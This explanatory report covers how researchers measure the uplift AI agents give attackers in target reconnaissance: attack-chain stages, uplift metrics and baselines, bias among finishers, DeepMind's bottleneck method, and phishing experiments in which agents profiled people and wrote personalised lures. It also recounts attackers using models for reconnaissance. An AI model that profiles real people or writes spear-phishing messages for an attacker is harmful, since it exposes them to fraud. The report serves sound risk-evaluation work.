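# How uplift from AI agents in target reconnaissance is measured

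## What is target reconnaissance, and what does uplift mean?

Target reconnaissance is the gathering of information about a person or an organisation before a fraud or an intrusion. For example, a fraudster might find out where someone works and who manages them before writing to them in the manager's name, or a criminal group might work out which software a hospital runs before trying to break into its network. People have long done this work by hand, and it takes time. AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser over many steps with little human direction, can now do at least part of it. Researchers, AI developers and governments want to know whether attackers who use agents research their targets faster, more cheaply or better than they otherwise would. This improvement is usually called uplift.

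Uplift is hard to measure, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Much of the information is already public, so an attacker could often find it without AI. Many people also do the same research for legitimate purposes. Security teams research their own employer to see what an attacker would see, journalists research the subjects of their stories, and recruiters research candidates and rival firms. An observer therefore often cannot tell what the research is for.

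The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report on how attackers use AI, describes a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters. The group used Gemini, Google's model, to look up defence and cybersecurity companies, their technical jobs and salaries. A real recruiter might have asked much the same questions, and the report notes that such activity blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance.

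### Reconnaissance and open-source intelligence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes reconnaissance in its glossary as gathering information before an attack, usually to find weak points, ways in and things worth taking. MITRE's *Reconnaissance*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, explicitly includes details about staff. It also covers both passive techniques, where an attacker only reads what others have published, and active ones, where the attacker probes the target's systems directly.

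Passive reconnaissance draws heavily on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means both information from sources anyone may lawfully consult and the work of collecting it. ODNI's *The INT of First Resort*, the US intelligence community's OSINT strategy, limits the term to publicly or commercially available information that answers a specific intelligence need. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a United Nations guide for people who investigate war crimes and human rights violations, gives a more detailed definition. It defines open source information as anything a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. Hacked material that someone has posted online technically qualifies, although the law or ethics may restrict its use. Information obtained by talking to another internet user does not qualify,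 so an attacker who writes to an employee to coax out a detail is doing reconnaissance but not OSINT.

Human rights investigators rely on these methods because they often cannot reach a crime scene until long afterwards, if at all. *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026), by a former teacher of open source reporting at Berkeley, notes that the methods reporters learn can also be used for stalking, harassment or impersonation.

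Attackers' research on people and their research on organisations need separate treatment. Research on people mostly serves fraud. It produces a profile, which attackers often use for spear phishing, where a deceptive message is written for one particular recipient. A good profile contains true facts about the right person, not a namesake, and makes the message more convincing. Research on organisations mostly serves intrusion, and it produces a picture of the target's systems and of who has access to them. A good picture leads to a way in, which researchers can check on a simulated network without involving any victim. The two kinds of research overlap in practice, because deceiving an employee is one way into an organisation. Google's analysts include mapping company hierarchies among the tasks that language models speed up for attackers.

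### The attack chain

Security analysts commonly describe an intrusion as an attack chain, a sequence of stages of which reconnaissance is the first. The model comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the US defence company Lockheed Martin, who adapted it from military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. It has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
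2. Weaponisation: the attacker prepares a malicious file or program.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the target, for instance by email.
4. Exploitation: a flaw in the software, or a mistake by the user, lets the malicious code run.
5. Installation: the code sets up lasting access to the machine.
6. Command and control: the machine connects back to the attacker, who can now direct it.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines.

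Hutchins and colleagues call this a chain because a failure at any stage interrupts the whole process. The later stages depend fairly directly on the first. According to MITRE, attackers use what they have learned to gain entry, to decide what to go after once inside, and to guide further reconnaissance. Poor research can lead to a message nobody believes or an attack on software the target does not run.

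The same logic limits what better reconnaissance can achieve, since the attacker still has to complete the other six stages. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) look for the bottlenecks in an attack, which are the stages whose difficulty or cost limits how many attacks succeed. Research on each victim may well be the bottleneck for a fraudster who writes to strangers. A group attacking a well-defended network may instead be limited by the search for a usable flaw, in which case faster research on the target changes little. Some frauds also skip most of the stages, such as those where an email persuades the victim to transfer money and nothing is installed on their computer.

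Reconnaissance is also hard for defenders to see. Hutchins and colleagues' table of defensive measures for each stage has four entries for delivery and only two for reconnaissance. When an attacker reads about a company on somebody else's website, the company's own defences record nothing. Analysts who catch an intrusion at a late stage have to assume that the earlier stages succeeded and try to reconstruct them. AI has changed this a little, because a company that runs a model can see what attackers ask the model, including questions asked long before any attack.

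### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot's user judges whether each answer is right and decides what to ask next, but an agent makes those decisions itself, in a loop. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, a controlling program gave the model a goal, a description of its surroundings and instructions for its tools. The model replied with a command, the program ran it and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model had solved the task or used up 30 turns.

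In reconnaissance, this means that an agent can use one finding to choose its next search without human input. Besides searching, it reads the results and decides what to pursue, and these two tasks probably account for much of the labour. Mistakes can also build on one another. An agent that mistakes someone with the same name for the target early on may fill the rest of the profile with facts about the wrong person. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems attempting long attack sequences still lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors.

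What a model can do also depends on the software around it, known as scaffolding. Bengio and colleagues cite cases where outside testers reportedly used scaffolding to get more cyber capability from a model than its pre-deployment tests had shown. A test score therefore measures a model together with its tools and instructions, and a low score may only mean that the tools were poor.

Attackers' use of AI agents has developed quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe a case from November 2025 in which, by an AI developer's account, an attacker automated 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion and left the critical decisions to people. Google's analysts wrote in February 2026 that attackers were interested in agents but that they had not yet seen agentic capabilities used in the wild. By September, Google was warning that attackers used agents to automate stages of their attacks with less human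 direction, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the improvement in what an actor can do with an AI system, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is whatever the actor would have used otherwise, such as a search engine, existing software or an older model. If an agent compiles an accurate profile of someone in ten minutes, that shows the agent is capable, but we can't judge the uplift without knowing how the same attacker would have done without it. The uplift is small if they would have needed fifteen minutes, and large if they would have needed two days or given up.

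Others define "uplift" differently, so two reports of it may have measured quite different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, which involves no human. The word also implies an improvement, although an experiment can find no effect or a harmful one.

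Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two forms of uplift. Capability uplift lets an actor do something they could not do before, which increases the number of people who can attack. For example, an agent might help a fraudster with no technical training correctly identify which of a company's systems are exposed to the internet. Throughput uplift lets an actor do what they could already do faster, more cheaply or against more targets, so each attacker can reach more victims. For example, a fraudster who already writes well-researched messages to ten people a week might write to a thousand once an agent does the research. A study designed to find one form can easily miss the other. A test of whether novices succeed at a task would not detect that an agent lets an expert finish it in a tenth of the time.

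The distinction is useful but not clean. Rodriguez and colleagues list automated reconnaissance separately, under new risks from autonomous systems. They also argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the time, money or skill needed for stages that used to be slow, expensive or skilled. A large enough reduction can have effects that look like a new capability. If researching one person takes two hours, a fraudster will do it only for victims who seem worth the trouble. If it takes two minutes of the fraudster's time, people who would once have received a clumsy mass email can receive a tailored one. Those people then face a new kind of attack, even though the fraudster has learned nothing new.

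Most assessments up to early 2026 described uplift mainly as higher throughput. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI mainly added speed and scale, though the model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now old. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues similarly judged that AI had mostly accelerated or scaled up existing attack methods. Both judgements predate Google's reports of autumn 2026.

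### Four kinds of evidence

Tests of agents alone give a system a task and score the result. Many use capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), self-contained hacking exercises that the agent solves by finding a hidden string. Others use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where researchers can safely test multi-stage attacks. Such tests are easy to repeat and allow direct comparison between models, but they do not show what a human attacker would gain, because they usually include no human. Bengio and colleagues point out that scores can be too high if the answers were in the model's training data, and too low if the model fails at a point where a person could easily have stepped in. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing evaluations focused heavily on exploiting software flaws and covered reconnaissance comparatively little.

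In experiments on recipients, researchers send people messages based on different amounts or kinds of research, some of it done by AI, and count how many people respond. This is the most direct way to learn whether better information about a target changes what the target does. It cannot show how much money a real fraud would have taken, because researchers have to stop well short of harm and clicking a link is a much smaller step than transferring money. It also does not show whether a criminal would have gone to the trouble of running the campaign.

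Human uplift studies compare how people with and without AI access perform on the same task. Because participants are assigned at random, these studies provide the best available evidence that AI caused a difference. However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that participants in the control group can use commercial AI tools outside the test environment, and that bonuses for good performance give them a reason to. This problem applies equally to reconnaissance, and would usually make the measured uplift too small. The results also become outdated quickly and generalize poorly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of model, task and participants, not about AI in general.

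Incident reports describe real attacks on real victims and defences, which no experiment can match, but they lack a comparison because nobody observes the same attack without AI. In one of Google's February cases, a Chinese group used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on particular people, including targets in Pakistan. Google saw no direct targeting as a result, but the group soon included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign. The research may have shaped the campaign, or the group may have been planning to go after such targets anyway. Bengio and colleagues add that a rise in recorded attacks can reflect better detection as well as AI assistance. The reports also come largely from companies with products to sell. For example, the summary of Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) says that attackers are shifting to autonomous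 attacks and presents a Google product for stopping them. This is a reason for caution about how typical the incidents are, though not for doubting the incidents themselves.

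## How is uplift calculated, and against what baseline?

Researchers report uplift as a difference in success rates, a ratio of success rates, a ratio of completion times, the cost per successful result, or the number of targets handled per day. The same experiment can show a large uplift on one of these measures and a small one on another.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 volunteers each try to compile an accurate file on one person who has consented to it. Researchers randomly assign 100 of them to use an ordinary search engine and the other 100 to use both the search engine and an AI agent. Labour costs $30 an hour. Without the agent, 40 of 100 volunteers succeed, and the average attempt takes three hours, or $90 of labour. With the agent, 52 of 100 succeed, and the average attempt takes one hour and costs $32, including $2 in charges for the model.

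### Five measures

In the table below, p is the share of attempts that succeed, t is the average time per attempt and c is the average cost per attempt. H is the length of the working day (eight hours here), and h is the human time per target. Subscript 0 marks the group without AI and subscript 1 the group with it.

| Measure | In words | In symbols | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | Success rate with AI minus success rate without | p₁ − p₀ | 12 percentage points |
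| Ratio of success rates | Success rate with AI divided by success rate without | p₁ / p₀ | 1.3 |
| Ratio of completion times | Average time without AI divided by average time with it | t₀ / t₁ | 3 |
| Cost per successful result | Average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate | c / p | $225 without AI, about $62 with it |
| Targets handled per day | Working hours divided by human hours per target | H / h | 2.7 without AI, 8 with it |

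Uplift can be calculated as the difference between two success rates or as their ratio, and the ratio can make a small change look large when success is rare. An increase from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate, as does an increase from 40% to 80%, but the first adds one success per hundred attempts and the second adds forty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms for this reason. For example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

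The formula for cost per success comes from *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), which used it to compare models on benchmark questions. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, one success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is c/p. The cost is infinite if the model never succeeds.

Assuming that repeated attempts are independent is questionable for reconnaissance, because someone who has left almost no public trace stays hard to research however often an attacker tries. A fraudster who will accept any victim can move on to someone else, so an average over many targets describes the fraudster's costs fairly well. The average is much less informative about a spy's costs when the spy needs one particular official.

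The formula also leaves out the cost of checking which results are correct. With the agent, 48 of the 100 attempts fail, and some of those may produce files that look correct. If checking each of the agent's files takes another hour of labour, the cost per success rises from $62 to $119, and the advantage over working by hand shrinks from 3.7 times to 1.9 times.

The number of targets per day depends on whether researchers count elapsed time or the time a person spends working. The person's working time matters more, because one person can run several agents at once. A volunteer who is busy for only ten minutes of each hour could run six agents and handle 48 targets a day instead of 8. The measure also counts all files, correct or not. If only correct files are counted, the example gives 1.1 a day without AI and 4.2 with one agent per person.

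### How one experiment can support two headlines

The standard formula for a 95% interval around the difference in success rates is (p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀], where n is the number of people in each group. In the example, the interval runs from roughly −2 to 26 points. It includes zero, so by the usual convention the uplift is not significant. Over the same 200 attempts, however, the cost per success falls from $225 to about $62, so a team could honestly report either no significant uplift or successes that are almost four times cheaper.

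These results are compatible because most of the saving has nothing to do with the success rate. Attempts became 2.8 times cheaper ($90 against $32) and succeeded 1.3 times as often, and multiplying the two gives 3.7. Even if the agent actually lowered the success rate by two points, the bottom of the interval, a success would cost about $84, still well under half of $225. (A full analysis would put an interval around the costs too, since some attempts take much longer than others.)

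The non-significant result does not rule out an effect, since the interval also includes a gain of 26 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12-point gain at the conventional 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 270 people per group. At the stricter 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new claims about AI's effects, they would need about 450 per group. Few studies are that large. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running human uplift studies, and the studies discussed had a median of 110 participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to state what an uplift experiment does and does not have the statistical power to show.

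*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes replacing the verdict "significant" or "not significant" with an estimate, an interval and a graded description of the evidence. Its template for claims requires researchers to name the people, the task, the kind of AI access and the alternative. In that form, the example would read roughly, "Among volunteers compiling files on consenting people, access to this agent raised the success rate by an estimated 12 points (95% interval −2 to 26), compared with a search engine alone."

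### The choice of baseline

Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline, such as a search engine alone. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies restrict the control group to basic internet search, while others allow human experts or alternative software. In the next table, the agent's result stays fixed at 52 successes in 100 and $62 per success, and only the baseline changes. All the figures are invented.

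| Baseline | Successes per 100 | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Agent's change in success rate | Agent cheaper by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5 | $90 | $1,800 | +47 points | 29 times |
| Search engine | 40 | $90 | $225 | +12 points | 3.7 times |
| Existing software | 45 | $54 | $120 | +7 points | 2.0 times |
| Last year's model | 48 | $36 | $75 | +4 points | 1.2 times |
| Hired expert | 95 | $228 | $240 | −43 points | 3.9 times |

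The same agent provides a large uplift over having no tools but only a small one over last year's model. It is much less reliable than a hired expert but costs a little over a quarter as much, a trade-off that would suit a fraudster with thousands of possible victims better than a spy with one target.

The right baseline depends on the attacker. Almost no attacker works without tools, so a "no tools" baseline will exaggerate uplift. A hired expert is a sensible baseline for a group with money. Erol and colleagues use one, but they assume that qualified experts are nearly always right, which is more plausible for exam questions than for research on strangers.

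The most common baseline is probably a search engine. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of weapons risks, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define "material uplift" as an increase over what someone could achieve with other publicly available research or tools, and they gave their control group internet access through a traditional search engine. This comparison is becoming harder to interpret because search engines now include AI, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, so the control group gets some AI help too.

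"Publicly available tools" now also include other companies' models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a new model with both existing tools and proprietary models, and reports that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. Erol and colleagues make the comparison by finding the cheapest way to get a correct answer before the new model came out, whether from an older model or a human expert, and counting as gain only the amount by which the new model reduces that cost. In the table, the cheapest earlier option is last year's model at $75, so the new agent's gain is about $13 per success.

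Small gains can add up, however. Last year's model had already cut the cost from the $120 it took with existing software, so the two models together saved about $58. A developer who compares each release only with the one before will never report that total. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same image for baselines that shift while absolute risk rises. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk.

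Reporting uplift against two baselines makes sense. Comparing a new model with last year's shows how much one release adds, which matters for the argument about marginal risk. Comparing it with a fixed baseline without AI shows how much AI as a whole has changed the attacker's work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a fixed baseline, first estimating each risk assuming that attackers make no significant use of AI.

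Whatever the baseline, an uplift result goes out of date quickly as AI systems improve. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same hacking challenges that people with chatbots had mostly failed in a trial a few months earlier, and the agents solved each one in under an hour.

### Why times among finishers mislead

Studies often measure speed only among people who completed the task, since nobody else has a completion time. This can give badly wrong answers. In another invented case, ten volunteers have up to six hours each. Without AI, four of them would finish, each in two hours. With AI, the same four would finish in one hour each, and two weaker volunteers who would otherwise have failed would finish in five hours each. The average time among finishers would rise from 2 hours to about 2.3. Comparing only finishers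 would therefore suggest that AI slowed people down, even though it halved the time of the original four and helped two more people succeed.

The bias can also make AI look faster than it is. If people with an agent accept its first answer, they may get the easy targets right quickly and the hard ones wrong. The finishers' times then come mostly from easy targets.

This problem is well known in medical trials, where patients who die have no later measurements. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but it does not make the survivors comparable if the treatment affects who survives, as *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* explains. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* describes the closest parallel, in which a treatment prolongs the lives of frail patients, so comparing only survivors gives a biased estimate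 of its effect on those who would have lived either way. In economics, Ham and LaLonde (1991), in *Estimating the Effect of Training on Employment and Unemployment Durations*, showed that simple comparisons of how long people spent in and out of work were biased even though the job-training programme had assigned people at random.

One remedy is to divide the total time spent on all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes, as *SkillJuror* (2026) does when comparing AI agents. If everyone who fails uses the full six hours, the ten volunteers spend a total of 44 hours and succeed four times without AI, compared with 38 hours and six successes with it. Time per success falls from 11 hours to 6.3, which reflects the results much better.

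Leaving out failures also understates the cost of each success. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives a hypothetical in which each attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding for $1, a 10% chance of succeeding for $100, and a 10% chance of failing after spending $100. Successful attempts cost $12 on average, but the cost per success is about $23 when spending on failures is included.

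In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report a RAND trial in which novices with AI were 2.2 times faster at hacking challenges, but the figure covers only those who completed a challenge and is not statistically significant.

The evaluation organisation METR timed people to establish how long software tasks take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) counts only the successful attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking expertise or getting bored. Often fewer than half the people succeeded on the longer tasks, and METR expects that it underestimated how long those tasks take. A human baseline that is too fast makes an AI system's advantage look too small.

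### DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

The measures so far apply to a single task. To judge what a cheaper task means for a whole attack, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a four-stage method. They compare it to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains typical attacks, and they want to track how AI changes the cost of carrying them out.

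In the first stage, the team selected seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on Google's records of past incidents, and selected the types based on how common and severe each one is and how much AI seemed likely to help.

The second stage is the bottleneck analysis. Besides studying records of real intrusions, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. For each phase, the experts estimated the days of work and direct spending a typical Google security expert would need to repeat the attack without AI. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

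Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven of the 13 attacks and accounted for 19.2% of the cost on average. Weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious program, was a bottleneck in nine and accounted for 35.9%. If a phase makes up a share s of the total cost and AI cuts the cost of that phase by a factor of k, the total cost falls by a fraction s × (1 − 1/k). Better reconnaissance can therefore save at most 19.2% on average. The saving would be about 14% if an agent cut the cost of reconnaissance by a factor of 3.7, as in the invented example.

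The estimates are rough. For six of the attacks, only one expert made the initial cost estimates, and a second then commented on them. The experts also had to assume a skilled professional attacker, and a novice's costs would probably be distributed quite differently. Most importantly, the sample consists of exceptionally damaging operations such as Stuxnet and NotPetya, which needed elaborate custom software. Ordinary fraud needs much less custom software, so research on the victim is likely to be a larger share of its cost. Rodriguez and colleagues list only three bottlenecks in phishing, and one is gathering information about the target.

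In the third stage, evaluators test a model on the bottlenecks, ideally under realistic conditions. The proposed metrics are completion time compared with people or non-AI tools, success rate, the skill a user still needs, and how easily the model can repeat the task against many targets. The published test was narrower. It reported the share of 50 capture-the-flag challenges that one model solved and did not directly measure time or money saved.

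The fourth stage combines the results into a "cost differential score" for the model, where a higher score means more potential to reduce the cost of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues present a heat map that shades each phase of each type of attack by its potential cost reduction, but they give no formula or value for the score. Calculating one by adding up s × (1 − 1/k) over all the phases would require a measured k for each phase, which solving a challenge doesn't provide.

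### Do cheaper stages mean more harm?

The method assumes that a model which makes stages of an attack cheaper will lead to more harm. This is reasonable when attackers are limited by money or labour. Suppose a fraudster spends $225 on each accurate file and $25 on the rest of the attack. With the agent from the invented example, the total per target falls from $250 to about $87. The fraudster can now profit from attacking people from whom they expect to steal between $87 and $250. If many people fall in that range, a threefold fall in cost could produce far more than three times as many victims.

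The assumption fails when another stage limits the operation and the savings can't be used to expand that stage. Suppose a criminal group can research ten people a day but has only enough bank accounts to receive money from two. If an agent raises the research to forty people a day, the group saves on labour and makes more profit, but it still can't take money from more than two people a day until it finds more accounts. A stage's share of the cost doesn't show whether it sets the limit, because something cheap can still be in short supply.

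In practice this limit is often less strict, because staff who no longer do research can write to victims instead, and better research can ease a bottleneck elsewhere. For example, it can show which targets run software that the group already knows how to attack. A method that estimates the cost of each stage separately would miss that effect and underestimate the uplift. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, notes that critical bottlenecks may occur at any stage of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating measurement on bottleneck tasks where a small uplift could quickly increase the number of successful attacks.

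Even a well-chosen bottleneck test doesn't measure what attackers decide to do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that assessments must also consider whether attackers adopt the models and how much damage the resulting attacks could do. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves expect attackers to adapt as costs change. If AI makes heavily researched fraud cheaper, criminals may move towards it from other kinds of attack, and a sample of attacks drawn from past incidents would give it too little weight.

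## Do AI-built profiles of named people make fraud more effective?

AI-built profiles probably make people more likely to click on a fraudulent email, though by less than the headline figures suggest. In the largest field experiment, employees with some public information online were about 1.8 times as likely to click on an AI-personalised email as on a generic one. AI also makes this personalisation much cheaper. However, no published experiment appears to have measured whether better profiles increase the amount of money people lose.

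### A study of 101 volunteers

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (preprint 2024, journal version 2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 101 people and recorded who clicked on a link. They recruited volunteers through flyers on and around university campuses and through university email lists, and offered a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Volunteers stated their affiliation and field of work when they signed up.

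A university ethics board approved the study, including some deception. The volunteers agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails", but the researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that anyone would track their clicks. They explained everything afterwards.

The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. The control group received an adapted spam email. For the "human expert" group, the researchers wrote a single email using established principles of persuasion and sent it to everyone. In the fully automated group, an AI agent researched each person and wrote to them individually. In the last group, two of the researchers could correct the agent's work before it went out.

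| Group | Individual research | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | None | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated | By the AI agent | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | By the AI agent, with corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The click counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small groups. The automated emails had a click rate 42 percentage points higher than the control email (95% interval 20 to 65). The comparison with the experts is much less certain. Heiding and colleagues describe the AI emails as performing "on par" with the experts' email, but the interval for the difference runs from −28 to +27 points, so the AI emails could be much worse or much better. Narrowing that interval to ten points either way would take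 about 190 people per group.

A formatting error also affected 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of the 11 people who received those emails clicked, compared with five of the other 13. Chance could easily explain the gap, but the error makes the experts' 54% click rate a less reliable benchmark.

### How accurate were the profiles?

The researchers scored the agent's profiles themselves and judged that 88% contained correct and sufficient information about the right person, 8% described the right person but had little useful information, and 4% described someone else. If these figures cover all 51 people in the two AI groups, the 95% interval for the 88% is roughly 77% to 94%.

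This probably overstates how well the agent would have done for a fraudster who had only a name. The volunteers had supplied their affiliation and field, which, according to the paper, made it easy to find the right person even when the name was common. "Sufficient" also meant sufficient for writing an email, and the paper reports no independent check of individual facts and no count of what the agent missed.

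In their discussion, Heiding and colleagues contrast the 88% profile score with a figure of 25% from 2023 as a sign of rapid progress. But the 25% is the share of AI-written emails that needed no changes, and the paper has no profile scores for 2023. The share of emails that needed no changes rose from 25% to 71%.

### A field experiment with 7,741 employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger test. The team, led from TU Berlin, built the test into the regular phishing-awareness training at TU Braunschweig, another German university.

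Neither institution has an ethics review board, which the researchers say is common in Europe. Both institutions' data protection officers approved the research, the university's security officer and administration reviewed its design, and the elected staff council approved the training. Employees did not give individual consent and could not withdraw, because the training was compulsory and the staff council required anonymous click data. The researchers read every email before sending it and removed four. The university told all staff about the training a week before the first emails arrived.

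The researchers found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 employees and none for the other 3,731, who could therefore receive only generic emails. Among the employees with public information, 3,310 received an email personalised by AI, 100 received one personalised by a senior researcher, and 600 received a generic one as a control. The senior researcher used the same public information as the AI system and spent seven minutes on each person.

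The headline result is that personalised emails drew 2.74 times as many clicks as generic ones. The ratio is smaller in closer comparisons:

| Comparison | Click rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All personalised emails against all generic emails | 10.8% and 3.9% | 2.7 |
| AI-personalised against generic, among people with public information | 10.4% and 5.9% | 1.8 |
| AI-personalised against AI-written generic, among the same people | 10.4% and 6.8% | 1.5 |
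| Human-personalised against AI-personalised, among the same people | 24.2% and 10.4% | 2.3 |

(All these rates are shares of delivered emails. Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails, apparently because they divided by emails sent.)

The 2.74 figure is too high as a measure of what AI personalisation achieved. It includes the human-written emails, which did best. Most of its generic comparison group were also people without public information, who clicked on generic emails less often (3.6%) than people with public information (5.9%). The research institute, BIFOLD, gives a different figure, 2.4, in its own summary.

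The second row gives the fairest estimate of the overall effect, because the researchers randomly chose which people with public information received generic emails. The ratio is 1.8, with a 95% interval of about 1.25 to 2.5. AI personalisation produced between two and seven extra clicks per hundred people.

### Why did one study find 54% and the other 10%?

The volunteers in the smaller study had signed up to receive emails but did not know that any would be deceptive. Staff at Braunschweig had not volunteered, but they had been through earlier phishing exercises and knew that another was coming. The studies also used different AI systems, with Heiding and colleagues using leading commercial models of 2024 and Czybik and colleagues using small open models on their own hardware, partly to protect staff privacy. Czybik and colleagues got better profiles when they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting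 people.

Click rates also vary a lot between small studies. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier experiment with 112 people, reported click rates of 19–28% for a control email, 30–44% for emails written by GPT-4, and 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a persuasion framework. In a test that Heiding helped design for Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written emails. A figure such as 54% therefore shows how one group responded to one set of emails and is not a reliable forecast for the public.

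The ratios from the two main studies are more comparable and do not clearly conflict. In the smaller study, the automated emails drew 4.7 times as many clicks as the control, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 14, which overlaps the range from Braunschweig.

Czybik and colleagues argue that their click rates are a lower bound, because they used weak models and the staff had been trained and warned. That is plausible for the absolute rates but less clear for the ratio, because a warning should also reduce clicks on generic emails. The university also exempted the emails from its spam filter, which helped every group, though the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails in a separate check.

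### Better information, better writing and lower cost

An AI system could help a fraudster by finding better information about the victim, writing a better message, or doing either more cheaply. Reconnaissance covers only the information and the cost of finding it.

In the smaller study, the AI emails differed from the control email in both information and writing, so comparing them doesn't show which of the two increased clicks. The expert email used no research on individuals, only the knowledge that the recipients were students and researchers, yet it drew as many clicks as the emails based on AI-built profiles. Most of the increase from 12% to 54% could therefore have come from a well-written message on a suitable subject. The profiles may still have helped. When Heiding and colleagues asked recipients to explain their reactions, about 40% of those in the AI groups said that personalisation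 had increased their trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

The Braunschweig data allow a closer comparison, between personalised and generic emails both written by AI. The ratio is 1.5, but the result is borderline (p is about 0.06), with only 264 people in the generic group. The two kinds of email also came from different models and covered different subjects.

Longer profiles did not reliably make personalised emails more effective. Czybik and colleagues divided people into three groups by the length of their AI-built profile. The click rate on personalised emails was 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones. People with long profiles clicked on 5.5% of generic emails, so personalisation made almost no difference for them. The researchers suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and strayed from the specific facts. That fits their text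 analysis, but they did not assign profile length at random, and people with a large public presence may differ in other ways. It seems less likely that these people are more careful with email, because people with short profiles clicked on generic emails just as often.

With the same public information, the human writer drew clicks from 24% of recipients, against 10% for the AI system, which also suggests that information was not the main constraint. The human probably judged better which facts to use, or wrote better emails. However, the 24% rate comes from one writer and 99 delivered emails, and its interval runs from 17% to 34%.

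An experiment could isolate the value of reconnaissance by keeping the writer and the subject the same and randomly varying only the profile. One group would get emails written without a profile, another would get emails based on AI-built profiles, and a third would get emails based on profiles built by a human researcher. Detecting a difference as large as the one at Braunschweig would take about 570 people per group. No published study appears to have run this experiment and measured real clicks.

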